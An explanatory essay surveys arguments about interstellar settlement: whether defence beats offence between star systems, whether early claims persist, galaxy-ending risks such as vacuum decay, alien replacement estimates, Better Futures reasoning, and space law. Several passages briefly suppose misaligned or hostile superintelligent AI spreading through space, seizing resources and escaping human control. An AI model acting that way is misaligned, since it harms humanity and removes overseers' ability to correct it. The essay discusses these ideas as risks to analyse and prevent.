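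Projectiles can steer towards a moving target. One travelling at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, so the defender might see it coming and would only have to push it off course. A year before impact, a sideways push of 1 metre a second would make it miss by over 30,000 kilometres, unless it had enough fuel to correct its course. According to the critique, a late deflection takes far more energy, about 10²⁰ joules for a million-tonne projectile an hour away. But launching that projectile would take at least 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use at most a millionth as much energy as the attacker. If the projectile split into a million pieces, the defender would need about the same total energy but would have to find and hit every piece.

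Invasion ships, like long-range probes, must carry fuel for braking, as Millidge notes in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). Their exhaust would point at the defender for thousands of years. A magnetic sail would save the fuel but still give off radiation as it slowed the ship.

This argument is much weaker against very small invaders. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a mass of 30 grams for their probes. A replicator of that mass, slowing from half the speed of light over a thousand years, would release about 13 kilowatts on average, as much as five or six kettles, and might well arrive unnoticed. It would then have to multiply in a galaxy whose owners already use most of the matter and watch for anything that copies itself.

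Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would use far fewer resources than its attacker, and that conquest would usually take more resources than it gained. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy. But a prepared defender has to give up its Dyson swarms and dense computing centres, or be ready to lose them, and live in billions of scattered habitats that take longer to exchange messages.

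The critique also objects that the result is circular because it assumes two equally matched sides. This is its best point, since one civilisation could easily have a head start of millions of years. Millidge also thinks the sides would be much more evenly matched within a single galaxy, where a beam takes years or centuries to arrive. *Colder Wars* argues that deterrence would fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. This is most plausible for a young civilisation that still lives on a few planets, because one strike could destroy it. Humanity is in that position now, but Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, since nobody has attacked the Earth in the past billion years.

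### Whether early claims would last

If defenders win, Wiblin expects each galaxy to belong to whoever settled it first. A land grab lasting a few million years would determine who owned what for billions of years afterwards, and decisions on Earth in the next few centuries could permanently affect the result.

A civilisation safe from outsiders could still change its own values. If its values had a one-in-a-million chance of changing in each thousand years, they would have a 63 per cent chance of changing within a billion years. Locking in values for that long would take something far more stable than any human institution, such as AIs that constantly checked their goals against protected copies. The first settlement might therefore determine which civilisation owned a galaxy, but not what that civilisation would do with it.

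Much of the race could be over before anyone left the solar system. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks the first to start a Dyson swarm would probably gain a decisive advantage, unless someone had already gained one through AI. Another asks whether settling the solar system adds anything to the usual benefits of growing first. It could, because the supply of sunlight is limited. Suppose industry doubles every month and one company starts two months before its only rival. It will stay four times as large while both grow, so when all the sunlight has been claimed, it will hold 80 per cent of it. The rival cannot then catch up by growing.

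### One settlement that ruins the rest

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that spreading out could make a civilisation less safe. Having more worlds helps protect it from asteroids, but some dangers might spread from one settlement to all the others.

The clearest example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, concentrating enough energy in one place might tip a small region into a more stable state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody could detect it in advance or stop it. Stone also fears hostile superintelligences, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself on contact), and self-replicating probes that hunt down other civilisations.

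Stone gives a personal guess for each danger:

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

If each of N settled star systems has a chance p of setting off such a disaster in any century, the chance that at least one does so within t centuries is

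1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

As t grows, this approaches 1, however small p is. The next table gives the average wait for the first disaster.

| Risk per system per century | One system | A million systems | 100 billion systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 100 billion years | 100,000 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ years | 100 billion years | 1 million years |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²² years | 10¹⁶ years | 100 billion years |

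Stone concludes that if such dangers are real, a galactic civilisation will almost certainly destroy itself eventually. This assumes that the risk never falls towards zero. If the combined risk across all the systems were 1 per cent in the first thousand years and halved every thousand years after that, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent for ever. The formula also treats the systems as independent. If the same AI ran them all and would never do the fatal experiment, more systems would add no risk.

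The expansion of space also limits how far vacuum decay could spread. A bubble that started today could never leave the reachable universe, and one that started after the groups of galaxies had been cut off from each other couldn't leave its own group. But until then, all the settlements in a galaxy would share the danger.

In 2025 Stone expected attackers to win conflicts between star systems, but now thinks physics favours the defender. That makes hostile probes less alarming, but it doesn't help against vacuum decay. Stone's estimate of the chance that galaxy-ending dangers are real varies from day to day, between 20 and 70 per cent.

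### The limits Stone's argument would require

Stone thinks nobody should travel to other stars until a government exists that can prevent these disasters. This government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to know every route to disaster, watch for anyone following one, have the power to stop them, and deal with any aliens it met. Stone admits that several of these requirements together describe God, or at least a superintelligence.

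Because a message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, a central government couldn't respond in time. Every star system would need its own guardian with the authority to act alone, and all the guardians would have to keep following the same rules for billions of years.

Stone has since considered less drastic limits. One is to cap the energy any settlement may control below the amount needed to cause a disaster. This would work only for dangers that take a lot of energy, and settlements could pool their shares, so someone would still have to watch them. Another is to send the same AI everywhere, but then every settlement would share any flaw it had. A third is to use distant stars only as unattended power stations, with nobody living there who could make an independent decision.

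These limits could also entrench a bad government, because an authority able to stop every dangerous experiment could also stop every rebellion. Stone regards a galaxy locked into suffering as worse than a destroyed one. Giving one system permanent power over everyone would be a very large sacrifice to guard against a danger that might not exist.

### What others might do with our share

If humanity died out before it left the solar system, other civilisations might settle the region instead. In *Other civilizations would claim 84+% of our cosmic resources*, Riché's best guess is that they would take 84 per cent of humanity's potential share, and the conservative estimate is 64 per cent.

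Riché uses two models of how often spacefaring civilisations arise and how they spread, by Finnveden in 2019 and Cook in 2022. Both are similar in spirit to the grabby aliens model. In Finnveden's model, humanity gets on average 5 per cent of the universe it could reach. If humanity didn't exist, 36 per cent of that would go unused and others would take the remaining 64 per cent. The figure of 84 per cent comes from measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs.

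Both figures depend on a disputed view about decisions. Under causal decision theory, people should count only what their actions cause. Under evidential decision theory, a choice also counts as evidence about what exact copies of the chooser are doing. In an infinite or extremely large universe, such copies probably exist far away. The next table is a made-up example with two equally likely kinds of universe.

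| | Nearly empty | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Resources humanity would claim | 100 | 10 |
| Share others would take if humanity failed | 0% | 90% |
| Exact copies of humanity | 1 | 100 |

Someone who ignores the copies weights the two universes 100 to 10, according to how much humanity could claim in each, and finds that others would take about 8 per cent of humanity's share. Counting the copies changes the weights to 100 to 1,000 and raises the figure to 82 per cent. The aliens are the same in both calculations, but the crowded universe gets more weight in the second because more copies are making the same choice there.

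Riché reports that without the copies, the share others would take is below 1 per cent on Finnveden's figures and below 50 per cent on Cook's. So the 84 per cent estimate shouldn't persuade anyone who rejects evidential decision theory. Riché also notes that resources may decay before others arrive, which might lower that estimate to about 79 per cent, and that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which would raise it.

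In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, Riché also guesses that aliens would create about 90 per cent as much value per unit of resources as humanity would. Multiplying 84 per cent by 90 per cent gives about 75 per cent, so human extinction would lose only a quarter of the value people usually assume. This makes preventing nuclear war or engineered plagues less important for the far future. It also means that a misaligned AI that spreads is worse than one that dies out, because it takes resources that aliens might have used well. In Riché's optimistic scenario, keeping a misaligned AI from spreading gains half as much as replacing it with an aligned one.

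The 90 per cent figure has little support. Riché argues that we know so little about alien values that we have no reason to expect ours to be much better. By contrast, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that settlement by aliens, other animals or uncontrolled AI could be worse on average than settlement by our descendants. We can also influence what our descendants do, but not what aliens do.

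### Which values an aligned AI would spread

If the first claims to resources last, it matters who controls an AI, as well as whether anyone does. An AI that reliably obeyed a dictator would be aligned with the dictator, and could extend the dictatorship to other galaxies as securely as it would extend a democracy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They list races to grab resources in space among these challenges, along with autocracy that relies on AI and digital beings that may deserve moral concern. They conclude that aligning AI isn't enough preparation.

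MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, makes a broader case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century Surviving, S, and the expected value of the future if we do avoid one Flourishing, F. The expected value of the future is then roughly

V = S × F

Suppose that S is 80 per cent and that a typical surviving future achieves 10 per cent of the best possible value. The last column adds Riché's idea by supposing that others would achieve 7.5 per cent in our place if we failed.

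| | S | F | Value if nobody replaces us | Value if others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | 9.5% |
| Better odds of survival | 90% | 10% | 9% | 9.75% |
| Better use of what survives | 80% | 20% | 16% | 17.5% |

Ten points of Flourishing add eight times as much value as ten points of survival if nobody replaces us, and 32 times as much if others do. But the higher figure doesn't apply to a misaligned AI that spread and kept others out, so preventing that catastrophe keeps its full value.

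The result depends on F being low. If F started at 90 per cent, a point of survival would be worth slightly more than a point of Flourishing. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, compares reaching a near-ideal future to a voyage to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large or the navigation is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the island is small. One reason is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, so failing at one would make the total low even if the others went well. A civilisation that scored 80 per cent on each of ten factors would achieve 11 per cent of the best possible value. A wealthy, free and peaceful society that mistreated trillions of digital minds might do far worse.

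*Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, examines whether people would come to aim at the good or, if they didn't, could still reach it by bargaining. Bargains could work very well in space. If one group mainly wants to preserve the Milky Way and another wants as much happy life as possible anywhere, the first could take one galaxy and the second billions, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. But both groups would need some power when they make the deal, which is a reason to worry about who controls the first powerful AI.

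According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against this view, because it is much less clear how anyone could improve Flourishing. In the example above, if the money that raised S by one point could raise F by only a twentieth of a point, spending it on survival would do two and a half times as much good. Rather than choose the best future now, MacAskill would aim for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future.

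The series also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse explains in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill left them out to make the argument more focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring. If these futures are likely enough to make F negative, raising the chance of survival without also raising F does harm.

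Preventing loss of control still comes first in AI safety, since people who have lost control can't do much to improve the outcome afterwards. But some of the work on concentrated power and the treatment of digital minds has to happen before alignment is solved. If an aligned AI sent out probes a year after that, the probes could carry its owners' values.

### Rules for claims in space

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Article II says that outer space is "not subject to national appropriation", so no country can claim the Moon, Mercury or another star by planting a flag or building a base. Countries must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and may not put nuclear weapons in orbit.

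The Outer Space Treaty doesn't say clearly who owns the resources a company extracts in space. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract, and the Artemis Accords, which dozens of countries have signed since 2020, say that extraction doesn't inherently amount to a national claim. The 1979 Moon Agreement would treat the solar system's resources as the common heritage of mankind and have an international body manage them once mining became feasible, but the United States, Russia and China haven't joined it.

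The Outer Space Treaty leaves a larger gap for Dyson swarms. A country that surrounded the Sun with collectors could say it had claimed no part of space. The treaty lets everyone use space freely, and the country would still own the collectors, as countries and companies keep ownership of what they launch. Other countries could object that it had failed to show "due regard" for their interests, but the treaty sets up no court to decide this. Any country can also withdraw with a year's notice. If industry doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in that time.

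New rules could give every country a share of the sunlight or, in a milder version of Stone's ban, prohibit launches to other stars until most countries agreed on terms. Countries would probably agree most easily before anyone knew who was going to win. Suppose three countries each have a one-in-three chance of taking everything. If each would rather have a guaranteed third, all three should sign an agreement to split the resources equally. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign.

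The obvious objection is that all this is premature. Nobody can yet launch a serious mission to another star, and Stone cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus in which the median date for the first one is 2248. Stone also accepts that any detailed plan made today for a galaxy would probably be very bad, and that an aligned superintelligence would replace it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people can't always leave such decisions to future AI, since some decisions may come up before there is an AI that anyone can trust. This is a good argument for a temporary ban, but not for a galactic constitution. As with a pause in AI development, the main danger is that the ban might never end, so it should expire unless countries renew it.

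Some early launches could be reversed, because a faster craft could overtake a slow one. A craft that left for the nearest star at 1 per cent of light speed would take about 420 years to get there, and one that left 300 years later at half the speed of light would arrive first. Fast probes would be much harder to catch. If a probe left at 99 per cent of light speed and a pursuer set out ten years later at 99.9 per cent, the chase would last about 1,100 years, and pursuers would have to catch every probe to reverse the launch.
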